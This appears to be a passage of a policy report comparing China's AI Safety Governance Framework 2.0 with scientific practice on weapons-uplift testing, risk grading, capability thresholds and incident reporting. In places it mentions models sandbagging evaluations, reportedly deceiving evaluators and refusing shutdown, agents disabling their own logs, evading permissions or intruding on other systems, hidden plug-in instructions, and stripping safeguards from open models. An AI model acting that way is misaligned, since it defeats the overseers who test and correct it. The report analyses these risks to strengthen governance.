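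Tests can also mislead when testers make a wrong assumption about the weapon. Many assessments of biological risk assume that production depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people struggle to pass on in writing. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that this assumption and inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. It discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. One bomb-maker's success with chemistry is weak evidence about growing viruses, but it is a good reason for testers to check how far written instructions can take a novice.

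The 2025 Singapore Consensus treats testing for dangerous capabilities as unfinished work. Its priorities include precise, repeatable measurements and ways for outsiders to audit a developer's risk assessment. Companies' own policies are also weak in this area. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the median company scores 17% on risk analysis and evaluation. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would still score only 39%, the lowest such score among the four areas in the study. A fair comparison with China therefore has to recognize that developers elsewhere only partly follow the method scientists recommend.

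### Weapons knowledge in versions 1.0 and 2.0

Framework 2.0 lists "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons among its risks. According to the reasoning reproduced in China Daily, developers train models on broad datasets that may include foundational knowledge about these weapons, and some systems also have retrieval-augmented generation tools. The framework warns that extremists or terrorists could use these capabilities to acquire know-how and even to design, make and use weapons, "undermining existing control regimes". Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses.

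In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches the web or a collection of documents, adds the passages it finds to the user's question, and composes an answer from them. The model does not need to have learned the material in training, but it must understand the documents well enough to explain them, combine them or point out which one is wrong. It could therefore give a usable summary of forty technical papers it had never encountered to a person who would get lost in them.

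TC260 had already listed this hazard in version 1.0, under the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies", a phrase from export control. It described AI as "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use such weapons. The same item covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities. In 2025, version 2.0 added an explanation of how the knowledge gets out and named extremists and terrorists as people who might obtain it.

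The older sentence is closer to the scientists' idea of uplift because it concerns how much easier a task becomes for someone without training. A tester could turn it into an experiment almost directly. The 2.0 passage gives more detail about the route but is mainly about access to knowledge. That is harder to connect to a measurement because people already have some access to this knowledge.

The framework's vocabulary is closer to arms control than to AI safety. Scientists usually write of CBRN risks, which include radiological weapons. The framework's list omits radiological weapons and includes missiles, much as UN Security Council Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. The Beijing red lines could have influenced version 1.0, but China's non-proliferation officials had used similar terms for decades, so the drafters would not have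 needed foreign prompting to apply them to AI.

Other Chinese texts vary in how much they cover these risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that the government's arms control white paper mentioned the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but no other CBRN risk from AI and no cyber misuse. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, has a chapter on terrorists' use of highly capable language models. The report grew out of meetings in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. By September 2026, the regulator was also raising the risks of combining AI with biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

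### Keeping sensitive data out of training

The main technical countermeasure in version 2.0 is to "ensure exclusion of sensitive data" about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. Version 1.0 contains the same instruction in almost the same words. The drafters expanded their account of the danger in 2025 but kept the 2024 remedy, which does not address the route they added, because excluding a document from the training data does not stop a system from finding and reading it later.

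Version 1.0 also has two measures that apply after training. First, providers should cut features that people might abuse and keep services within a preset scope. Second, they should improve their ability to trace the end use of AI systems, to prevent the systems from being used to make weapons of mass destruction. Version 2.0 keeps the end-use measure. In principle, these controls could catch a dangerous user of a retrieval system, but only where the provider runs the system and can see what its customers do.

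Developers can exclude data from training once, before anyone has access to the model. This safeguard does not depend on recognising malicious users or on refusals that someone might talk the model out of. A model that never saw the material also has less to reveal than one that learned to refuse, which still contains the knowledge.

It is hard to decide what to exclude from training data. A manual for a nerve agent is easy to rule out, but a paper on how a virus binds to human cells might help both vaccine researchers and attackers, and removing all such papers would make models worse at medicine. Some dangerous knowledge comes only from combining harmless facts, which a capable model might do itself. A filter that works on English papers may also miss the same content in a scanned table or another language.

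For these reasons, a developer cannot tell from the filter alone whether it worked. Someone has to question the finished model, with and without retrieval tools, and compare its help with what a person could find alone. This evaluation measures how much of the capability remains after filtering. The drafters accept that training data may contain foundational weapons knowledge, so they had good reason to ask for such an evaluation.

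### Open-weight models and "malicious models"

The case for testing is stronger when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Sheehan and Singer consider Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of doing so.

The framework warns that flaws in a base model can spread to models built on it, a risk version 1.0 already listed under "model reuse". It also warns that open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". A criminal might take a capable model, train away its refusals and add material on fraud, malware or weapons.

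Developers and users both want to repair accidental flaws, but someone who makes a malicious model intends it to be harmful. The framework's only countermeasure here is stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which therefore helps with accidents but does little about criminals. A useful assessment of the criminal risk would measure how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards and how much help the model would then give.

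The 2026 International AI Safety Report notes that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, so an output test on the published version shows little about the versions that will circulate a month later. Since the developer cannot recall the model, it can act on the results of a capability evaluation only before release. Excluding dangerous material from the training data is also most valuable for open-weight models because every copy lacks the excluded knowledge, although a determined group could supply it from its own documents.

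*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares practice in the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, and reports no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of release, in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment. Framework 2.0 calls for assessment, but it would fit this scheme only if it also set release conditions.

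Restricting open models would have drawbacks for security as well as for business. According to The Standard, the model platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse a July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Chinese developers cite such defensive uses to argue for open release. The argument is sound for cybersecurity, where defenders need to use the same techniques as attackers. It applies much less to weapons knowledge, since few defenders need a downloadable model that explains how to make a nerve agent.

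### The proposed AI safety assessment system

Framework 2.0 asks for testing in general terms. Its chapter on governance measures calls for "establishing an AI safety assessment system", which Sheehan and Singer single out as notable. Geopolitechs also lists evaluation systems among the measures. Neither account mentions who would run the tests, which abilities they would cover or what would happen to a model that did badly.

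The most specific instruction on testing, quoted from the Tsinghua glossary in the previous section, is for developers to regularly test whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control (*shikong*). It specifies who does the testing, and it seems to concern the model's own abilities or conduct, since checking for forbidden outputs would reveal little about whether people could still control the system.

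The framework uses *shikong* in two senses, so it is unclear whether this instruction covers weapons. The natural reading is that it doesn't, since the same measure deals with weapons by controlling end use. A cautious developer could read the test as covering weapons too, but one with a release deadline could just as reasonably read it narrowly. No passage that Sheehan and Singer or China Daily quotes calls for measuring how much a model helps someone trying to make a weapon.

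When version 3.0 came out in September 2026, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft it, gave more detail on testing in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV. He described a combination of self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators, with tests that change as the technology does. He did not say what would happen to a model that failed.

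Wang Zhiwei, of CAC's data and technology support centre, which also helped to draft 3.0, was more critical in the same report. He said there was still no routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safety guardrails. Such tests would be useful for finding defects and measuring how well a model refuses, but they would not show how much the model could help someone whom the guardrails failed to stop.

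Version 3.0 may go further elsewhere. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a column on the Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that it discusses real cases of models that deceived evaluations and refused to shut down. A column is weak evidence of what an official text contains. If it is right, the drafters took up the problem of unreliable tests within months of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, but the incidents had already happened and the drafters could have followed them in the news.

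### Whether the method matches

Framework 2.0 and the scientific texts describe the same hazard in substance, so on the opening section's scale they share more than a word. In both, the concern is that general-purpose models that have learned from dual-use material could help people without expertise or access acquire weapons that could kill on a large scale. Framework 2.0 also describes a mechanism, retrieval, that a technically informed reader would recognise.

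The framework matches far less well on method. It covers one step of a capability evaluation, choosing a harmful ability, since it names the weapons. The comparison with an unaided person appears only as an idea, in version 1.0's sentence about non-experts. The passages on weapons don't mention elicitation or a threshold that would trigger a decision. The five risk levels in version 2.0 could in principle supply such a threshold, but they depend on a system's application, intelligence and scale rather than on a measured ability to help make weapons.

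A developer could therefore follow the advice on weapons by filtering its data and tracing its customers, and still not know how dangerous its model is. If it then published the weights, it could no longer trace who uses the model, and nobody would have checked whether the filtering worked.

### Institutes and standards as the place for testing

Supporters of the Chinese approach can reply that the details of testing belong in standards and in the work of specialist institutes rather than in a framework. According to The Standard, China relies on developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. Sheehan and Singer describe a similar plan, in which technical standards and model evaluations guide the technology without heavy regulation.

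China has some of the institutions needed to test for dangerous capabilities. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Concordia AI reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI also runs its own platform for monitoring frontier risks, which reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. People in China are therefore running tests close to the scientists' method and publishing unwelcome results.

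The reply is right about the division of labour, since a document of this kind would not be expected to list laboratory tasks. It is weaker on whether the institutions can do the job yet. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's evaluation system for frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States, and that measurement science was immature everywhere. Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization to replace the new association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance only months after the association's launch. CAICT, a state research institute for information technology, lists the growing difficulty of safety testing among the industry's problems in its 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*.

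Standards so far cover models' output more thoroughly than their capabilities. The test requirements in the recommended national standard for generative AI services, for example, mainly concern the content that a service produces. Concordia AI's work suggests that an institute can fill this gap by measuring what a model could do, but a private group's finding that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't oblige the developer to delay a release or add safeguards. The drafters could have given such findings force without writing a protocol, by asking developers to evaluate weapons-related abilities before release and to withhold the weights of any model that exceeded an agreed level of uplift.

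## Grading AI systems by risk

Framework 2.0's five risk levels could be used to decide which AI systems need the strictest safeguards. The levels depend on an application's setting, intelligence and scale. Many scientists and AI companies favour a method that starts with the model, in which developers measure its capabilities and apply safeguards if a result exceeds an agreed threshold. The two methods can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

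### Three factors and five levels

Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, but gave little detail. It also proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacity had reached a certain threshold, without giving a figure. Version 2.0 added the five levels and the three factors.

The application scenario is the job a system does and the sector it is used in, so a program that reads X-rays would presumably rank as riskier than one that recommends films. The level of intelligence is how capable the system is, and the scale of application is how widely people use it. An assessor uses these factors to place the system in one of five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

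Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer describe a formula for combining the factors. An assessor could average them or let the worst one decide, and the grade would depend heavily on that choice. Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". In GMT8 Press' English version of the official announcement, *"Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released*, the drafters "improve" and "optimize" the classification of risks but only research and explore how to grade them.

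The drafters left much of the detail to sector regulators, whom they ask to adopt and adapt the scheme. This makes sense because ten thousand users is a small number for a shopping app but a large one for a system that sets drug doses. Work on adapting the scheme has begun in education. Guo and Feng (2026), in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*, call for different risk thresholds and entry requirements for different educational uses of AI, partly because pupils are less able to judge what they read online. Their thresholds would be based on how dangerous a use is to children, regardless of how capable the model is.

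Sector regulators are poorly suited to grading general-purpose models, which are used in every sector. A banking regulator can grade a bank's chatbot, but neither a banking regulator nor an education ministry has much reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

OhmyNews lists the five levels among the additions in version 3.0, but SESEC had described them a year earlier. TC260 kept the three factors in version 3.0, whose principles call for grading risks by those factors and then choosing countermeasures to match.

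### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of measured performance at which a developer has to take particular precautions. The developer starts with a kind of harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon, and works out what ability a model would need to make that harm much more likely. It writes down this ability and the safeguards it would require, such as tighter security for the model's weights or limits on who may use it. It then tests each new model. If one reaches the threshold, the safeguards have to be in place before development or release goes ahead.

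Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a form of risk grading in Venice in September 2024, with early-warning thresholds to show when a model was nearing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to make a much stronger case that their models were safe.

Several large companies already had similar policies, which researchers call frontier safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000. It found the company policies practical and better suited to the newest models than the older standards, but the companies often did not explain why they set their thresholds where they did. They also left unclear how a test result translates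 into the likelihood and severity of harm, so a "high" level for cyberattacks could mean a very different amount of danger from a "high" level for biology.

Test results are also uncertain, so under METR's sample framework, developers add a safety margin that depends on how uncertain they are. For example, if a company thinks a model needs extra safeguards once it scores 60% on a test that is accurate only to within 10 points, the company would act at 50%. This margin helps with random error but much less with a model that recognises it is being tested and deliberately scores low. A threshold scheme could then put that model in its lowest tier.

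At least one leading Chinese developer has a threshold policy of its own. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes three levels at DeepSeek, a company known for publishing the weights of its models:

| Level | Capability of the new model | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | None beyond the ordinary |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, explicit approval, a test without guardrails; staged release considered |
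| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis and proof of an adequate safety margin, on record inside the company |

DeepSeek's levels compare its models with other companies' models and do not refer to any particular dangerous ability. The reasoning is presumably that a model adds little danger if anybody can already download a stronger one. This is a fair argument about a single release, but the threshold rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model, so a model that DeepSeek would hold back this year could fall into L1 next year with the same abilities. If several companies use this rule, each can cite the others' releases to justify its own. A threshold fixed to a specific harm avoids this problem, although somebody has to justify where to put it.

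### A customer-service bot and a laboratory model

In this invented example, one system is a weak customer-service bot with 200 million users. The other is a highly capable model used by 2,000 laboratory staff, which in tests gave novices substantial help with growing a dangerous virus. Suppose an assessor scores both systems on each factor of Framework 2.0 from 1 to 5, to match the five levels.

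| | Customer-service bot | Laboratory model |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | 2 | 4 |
| Level of intelligence | 1 | 5 |
| Scale of application | 5 | 1 |
| Simple average | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Average with scale counted twice | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Average with intelligence counted twice | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Highest mark decides | 5 | 5 |

With a simple average, both systems round to level 3, considerable risk. If scale counts twice, the bot is rated riskier, and if intelligence counts twice, the laboratory model is. If the highest mark decides the grade, both get the top level. All four rules are compatible with the three factors, so the factors alone don't determine which system deserves more attention.

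The bot is far below any capability threshold, so it triggers no safeguards. The laboratory model crosses the biology threshold, so the company has to put the agreed safeguards in place before staff use it. The small number of users does not lower the model's grade, though a list of known and vetted staff might meet some of the safeguards.

It can be a serious mistake to find a small user base reassuring when one person can do enormous damage. Suppose 2,000 staff use a model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying to misuse it in a given year. Suppose also that the model's help adds 1 percentage point to the chance that an attempt succeeds, and that a success would kill a million people. The expected toll from the model's help is 2,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 200 deaths a year. The danger would be easy to overlook because nothing would happen in nearly every year.

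The thresholds also miss the risk from the bot, which can do harm without any dangerous ability because it has so many users. If one in 10,000 of its 200 million customers loses 500 yuan through a wrong answer, 20,000 people lose a total of 10 million yuan, and a leak of the customer records would affect far more people. Scale is therefore a sensible thing to count for a regulator that spends most of its time on consumer services.

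The results also differ over time. If the company opens the laboratory model to the public, the model's grade under Framework 2.0 rises as users arrive, but its capability grade was already high when testing ended. If a single user can cause the harm, a grade that depends on the number of users will rise too late.

### The draft national standard

Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard for grading AI risks. It published the resulting text on 15 July 2026. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) lists this text as a draft for comments.

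The closing date for comments is less certain. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard* both give 13 September 2027, and China Briefing remarks on the unusual length of the consultation. But 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft came out, a much more usual length for a consultation, so 2027 may be an error that both sources repeat. The consultation may therefore still be open in October 2026, or TC260 may already be working through the comments. Either way, the standard is still a draft that nobody has to follow yet.

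According to China Briefing, developers and operators would classify an application by its scenario, its "intelligence capabilities" and its task, such as content generation, decision support or autonomous control. Task replaces the scale criterion used in Framework 2.0. The number of users could still affect the grade indirectly, since the grade depends on the likelihood of a risk and the severity of its impact, and a failure that reaches more people is usually worse. As in Framework 2.0, there are five levels. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition together with derivative risks, and ethics.

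The draft also partly settles how to combine the results, because the overall level follows the highest and strictest standard that applies. This would help the laboratory model in the example get the right grade, since its small user base could no longer offset one very severe risk. The assessor would still have to decide how to weigh a tiny probability against a million deaths, and China Briefing does not report how the draft handles this.

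China Briefing explains the draft's "level of intelligence" as the system's degree of capability and autonomy, and mentions no benchmark, test score or comparison with what people can do unaided. Two careful assessors could therefore place the same model at different levels. Autonomy is easier to judge, because an assessor can check which tools a system may use and whether a person has to approve its actions. But those are properties of the application, and a developer can change them without changing the model.

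This leaves companies with room to choose their grade. China Briefing advises them to learn the grading logic early and design products and human oversight around a target level, since changing a live product later costs more. This advice is useful if a company adds real human review to reach a lower level, but much less useful if it describes an autonomous system as decision support because a clerk approves everything the system proposes.

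The standard also leaves a gap for published weights. It covers AI applications, and a downloadable model is not yet an application because it has no scenario, task or operator until somebody builds a product with it. A developer could presumably publish a very capable model without grading it, while a small firm that puts the model into a homework app would have to grade the app.

Some Chinese researchers are trying to make grading more quantitative. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia and colleagues (2026) consider the existing schemes for large language models fragmented. They adapt DREAD, a scoring method from software security that rates a threat by its damage, how easily attackers can reproduce and exploit it, how many users it affects and how easy it is to discover. They use AI and human experts to analyse real security cases, and sort the main types of risk into high, medium and low.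 This would give assessors a firmer basis for grading than verbal descriptions. But the method scores threats rather than models, so it would not show at what point a new model's abilities call for more protection.

### Chinese, European and scientific origins

The scheme draws most heavily on China's older systems for grading networks and data. Since 2007, network operators in China have had to place their systems in one of five protection levels, according to whom a failure would hurt (individuals and organisations, society, or national security) and how badly. Level-three systems must be tested every year. The Data Security Law of 2021 calls for grading data in a similar way, by its importance and the harm that leaking or altering it would cause. CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already use the number of users as one factor in grading a service.

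China Briefing translates the names of the framework's upper four risk levels as general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. Chinese emergency law sorts accidents and disasters into the same four grades. The framework's levels seem to be based on these grades, with a "low" level added at the bottom.

Grading AI was also official policy in China before most of the scientific documents existed. Guo and Feng quote the Global AI Governance Initiative of 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, in which the Chinese government called for a system to test and assess risk levels and for management by category and grade. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to carry out that initiative, so its drafters did not need to get the idea of risk levels from foreign scientists.

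The European Union's AI Act is a more plausible influence than the scientific texts, at least on the application scenario. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* explains that the act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, either as part of a regulated product or in a listed field such as education, employment or law enforcement. Chinese lawyers have studied the act closely. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, a Chinese journal article, argues that China had the concept of tiered governance but no detailed rules, and recommends learning from the European ones. China Briefing says the draft standard echoes the act.

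The EU and Chinese approaches differ considerably, however. The EU act lists high-risk uses and attaches legal duties to them, whereas a Chinese assessor weighs several factors and assigns a level that carries no penalty. The EU act also has separate rules for powerful models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a rough measure of capability. Framework 2.0 combines use and capability in a single grade, which is why the laboratory model can get the same grade as the bot.

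The scientific documents have the weakest claim to have influenced the grading system. The level of intelligence is the only grading factor that resembles a capability threshold, but version 2.0 includes no way to measure it and no agreed response if a system reaches a given level. The drafters had time to include both, since the Venice statement came out a year before the framework. Chinese companies also knew of the idea. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu, now called Z.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to say what they would do if a model reached them.

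## Monitoring after release and reporting incidents

A risk level or test result describes a system as it was when assessed. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus both treat the period after release as a separate problem, and three of the four stages in Framework 2.0's life-cycle guidelines (deployment, operation and use) cover it. But China was monitoring networks and collecting incident reports long before it had large AI models, so a general similarity on this point is weak evidence that scientists influenced the framework. Stronger evidence would be Chinese monitoring for problems specific to the most capable models, such as unexpected abilities or evasion of oversight.

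### Why tests before release are not enough

Even a well-designed test covers far fewer situations than a model will encounter after release. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of revealing this. If the public holds 10 million conversations a day with the model, the dangerous behaviour will occur about 100 times a day. Even if the test found no dangerous behaviour, at the 95% confidence level the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 cases a day.

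Systems also change after release. A company may connect a model to a browser or a payment service months after the tests, and users may find prompts that improve its performance. The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice.

Some harms appear only when many systems act at once. For example, thousands of trading agents running on the same model might all sell after the same news, even if each one passed its own test.

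### What the scientific documents want watched

The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus are more specific about what to monitor than about how to report incidents. Neither sets a reporting deadline or names an authority that should receive reports.

Developers can monitor a model's behaviour by checking its outputs, recording the tools it uses, reading its written reasoning and measuring activity inside the network. They can also monitor how people use it. For example, one question about a laboratory technique is usually innocent, but it is suspicious if fifty linked accounts each ask about one step of the same synthesis.

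This work is expensive because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose software screens the 10 million daily conversations, catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 10,000 false alarms a day and find one real case in every 112 flags. A company with few reviewers has to choose which flags to read, and will probably start with those a regulator could punish it for.

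Incident reporting makes one company's discovery available to others. The 2026 report treats it as a way of gathering evidence about risks, so near misses matter as well as disasters. If an agent gets around a permission restriction without doing damage, developers of similar agents would still benefit from knowing.

None of this works well for open-weight models, because anyone can run a copy where the developer cannot see it. Researchers can instead track which modified versions appear on download sites, test them, and trace each one to its original model. The 2025 Singapore Consensus treated this wider monitoring as part of controlling AI systems. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) moves it and incident response to a new chapter on societal resilience, according to its table of contents. This makes sense because no single developer controls models that others have already downloaded.

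Providers that monitor their systems also need a way to intervene when they find a problem, such as blocking an account, withdrawing a tool, returning to an earlier version or stopping the service. Both editions of the Consensus therefore discuss monitoring and intervention together.

### The framework's guidelines for deployment, operation and use

The clearest statement on reporting is in version 1.0 of the framework, where TC260 asked service providers to monitor risks in real time and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to the competent authorities. It set no deadline and did not define an incident. TC260 also proposed that developers, providers and technical bodies share information about threats and incidents, supported by emergency plans and drills.

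Version 2.0 arranges its advice by stage. SESEC expects this to leave fewer gaps, because the stages follow the way companies build and run products. This arrangement also makes it less obvious which company should act, since one firm may train a model, a second build an app with it and a third run the app. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the framework still stresses clear responsibilities for developers, providers and users.

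The table draws on the descriptions by Geopolitechs, Jiang and Sheehan and Singer. They seldom name the people responsible, so the last two columns give the most natural reading of each measure.

| Measure | What somebody watches | Who does it | Who learns of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on third-party tools | Vulnerabilities in outside software that the system uses | The team deploying the system | That team, and perhaps the tool's maker |
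| Logs | The system's operation | The provider | Whoever investigates later |
| Content marking | The origin of AI-generated material | The provider adds the mark | Anyone who checks the material |
| Deepfake detection | Suspect material in government disclosures and court evidence | Officials and investigators | The office handling the material |
| Version rollback | Nothing by itself, since it is a remedy | The developer | Users, if they notice the change |
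| Shared risk databases | Known risks and past cases | Contributing organisations | Other organisations with access |
| Exchange of threat information | New threats as they emerge | Governments and technical bodies | Partners, including foreign ones |
| Complaint channels | Problems the public notices | Users | The provider or a regulator |

Logs come closest to what the scientists want, but their usefulness depends on what they record. Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. A record of logins and network addresses can help trace a hacker, but to reconstruct what an AI agent did, an investigator also needs its instructions, the tools it called, the results it received and any human approvals.

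The check on outside tools addresses a weakness of agents, which may follow instructions hidden in a tool. A calendar plug-in, for example, might contain hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's email. Geopolitechs lists this check under deployment, but a single check is not enough because the plug-in's maker could add the hidden text in an update after deployment.

Version rollback belongs to the research and development stage, presumably because a developer must save a working earlier version before it needs one. Rollback helps a company that runs the model on its own servers, but only after someone notices a fault.

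Content marks show where an image or text came from but reveal little about how a model behaves. Binding labelling rules now cover much of this area. Jiang reports that the framework also recommends deepfake detection to verify sources and cross-check suspect material, which again addresses misleading content.

The shared databases and the exchange of threat information most resemble scientific proposals for incident reporting. Their value depends on what companies have to contribute. A database of leaks and software flaws would help security teams, and including cases of models misleading their overseers would also help people studying loss of control. None of the three accounts mentions such cases among the contents.

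### Network incident response under CNCERT/CC

CNCERT/CC has worked on incident response since the early 2000s. It watches for malicious software, hijacked computers and fake websites, takes reports, warns the owners of affected systems and coordinates with similar teams abroad. The 2017 Cybersecurity Law required network operators to prepare emergency plans and report incidents. A national emergency plan from the same year sorted cybersecurity incidents into the four grades that Chinese emergency law uses for accidents and disasters.

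The law left the timing of reports vague. CAC addressed this in its Administrative Measures for Reporting National Cybersecurity Incidents, published on 15 September 2025, the same day as Framework 2.0. They took effect on 1 November 2025 and are a departmental measure, so they are binding on companies. CAC had released a draft for comment in December 2023, nine months before version 1.0 of the framework.

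The deadlines apply to incidents graded "relatively major", the second-lowest grade, or higher. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the authority that protects their sector. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cyberspace office. Other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace regulator. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the operator must submit a review of its causes, the response and the lessons.

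A leak of personal information about a million people or a direct economic loss of 5 million yuan counts as a relatively major incident. CNCERT/CC runs the hotline and website for reporting incidents.

The scientific documents have nothing as concrete as a four-hour deadline. Chinese officials also have a network for sharing what they learn. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *网安与AI治理路线不同* (2026), Wang Yingkang, a CAC cybersecurity official, told a conference in Singapore in October 2026 that China cooperates on cybersecurity information sharing and incident response with nearly 300 organisations in more than 80 countries and regions. He offered to extend this cooperation to security threats from AI agents, with risk notices and joint responses.

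### The emergency guide for generative AI

TC260 applied this practice to AI in its voluntary guide on responding to security emergencies in generative AI services. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) gives the issue date as 15 September 2025, while AI Safety in China gives the release date as 22 September. TC260 probably dated the guide a week before publishing it.

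*AI Safety in China* describes a four-part process: preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review. Providers should monitor a model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as system traffic, with automatic alerts. If something goes wrong, they should classify the incident, contain it by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators if it is significant. Afterwards, they should audit the incident and share what they learned.

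Severity depends on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The top level includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security, and the next level includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data.

The newsletter describes three types of incident: harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports ten categories, so the newsletter may have mentioned only the most important. China's national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents, GB/T 20986-2023, also has ten categories and four severity levels, and it uses the same kinds of severity criteria. The drafters very likely adapted the guide from this standard, which fits the newsletter's description of the guide as closely parallel to existing cybersecurity standards.

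The timing also points to domestic sources. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security* shows that TC260 published a draft covering classification, grading and emergency response on 18 December 2024 and took comments until the end of that month. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in late January 2025, although the interim edition was available earlier.

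Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* found references to AI safety in high-level plans for public safety and emergencies in early 2025, and President Xi called for emergency management of AI that April. This political attention may explain the guide's timing, while the cybersecurity standards explain most of its content.

### Whether a model's own misbehaviour is an incident

CAC's measures define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or its data or applications, and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause may be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a software or hardware fault, force majeure or another factor. Misbehaviour by an AI model could count as a software fault, but it would be an incident only if it had these effects. Even then, the reporting deadlines apply only above the threshold.

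The following invented cases show where the line falls. Researchers on AI safety would want to hear about all five.

| Event | CAC's reporting deadlines | TC260's emergency guide |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers steal the chat records of 2 million users | Apply, if the records identify the users | Covered as a data incident |
| An agent misreads an instruction and deletes a firm's orders, costing 6 million yuan | Probably apply, as a software fault | Possibly covered |
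| A model explains to a user how to grow a dangerous virus, and no attack follows | Do not apply | Possibly covered as harmful content |
| An agent switches off its own activity log, and nothing breaks | Do not apply | Not among the published examples |
| Criminals remove the safeguards from a downloaded model | Do not apply until they cause harm | No service provider to respond |

The fourth case matters most for loss of control, because an agent that disables its log damages the record people would use to oversee it. A company could follow both documents without telling anyone about such an incident. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require providers to deal with illegal content and report it, but this doesn't cover an agent that tampers with a log, because tampering doesn't produce illegal content.

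The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents shows a similar difficulty with responsibility. If the same thing happened between two Chinese companies, the victim would report it as an ordinary cyberattack. The agents' developer would know far more about why they acted as they did, but its duty to report would be much less clear because its own systems might be unharmed.

California's law on frontier AI, which the governor signed two weeks after Framework 2.0 came out, explicitly covers some behaviour of this kind. Developers have 15 days to report that a model used deception to subvert their controls or monitoring, if it did so outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. CAC's rules give most operators four hours, but they cover a different kind of event.

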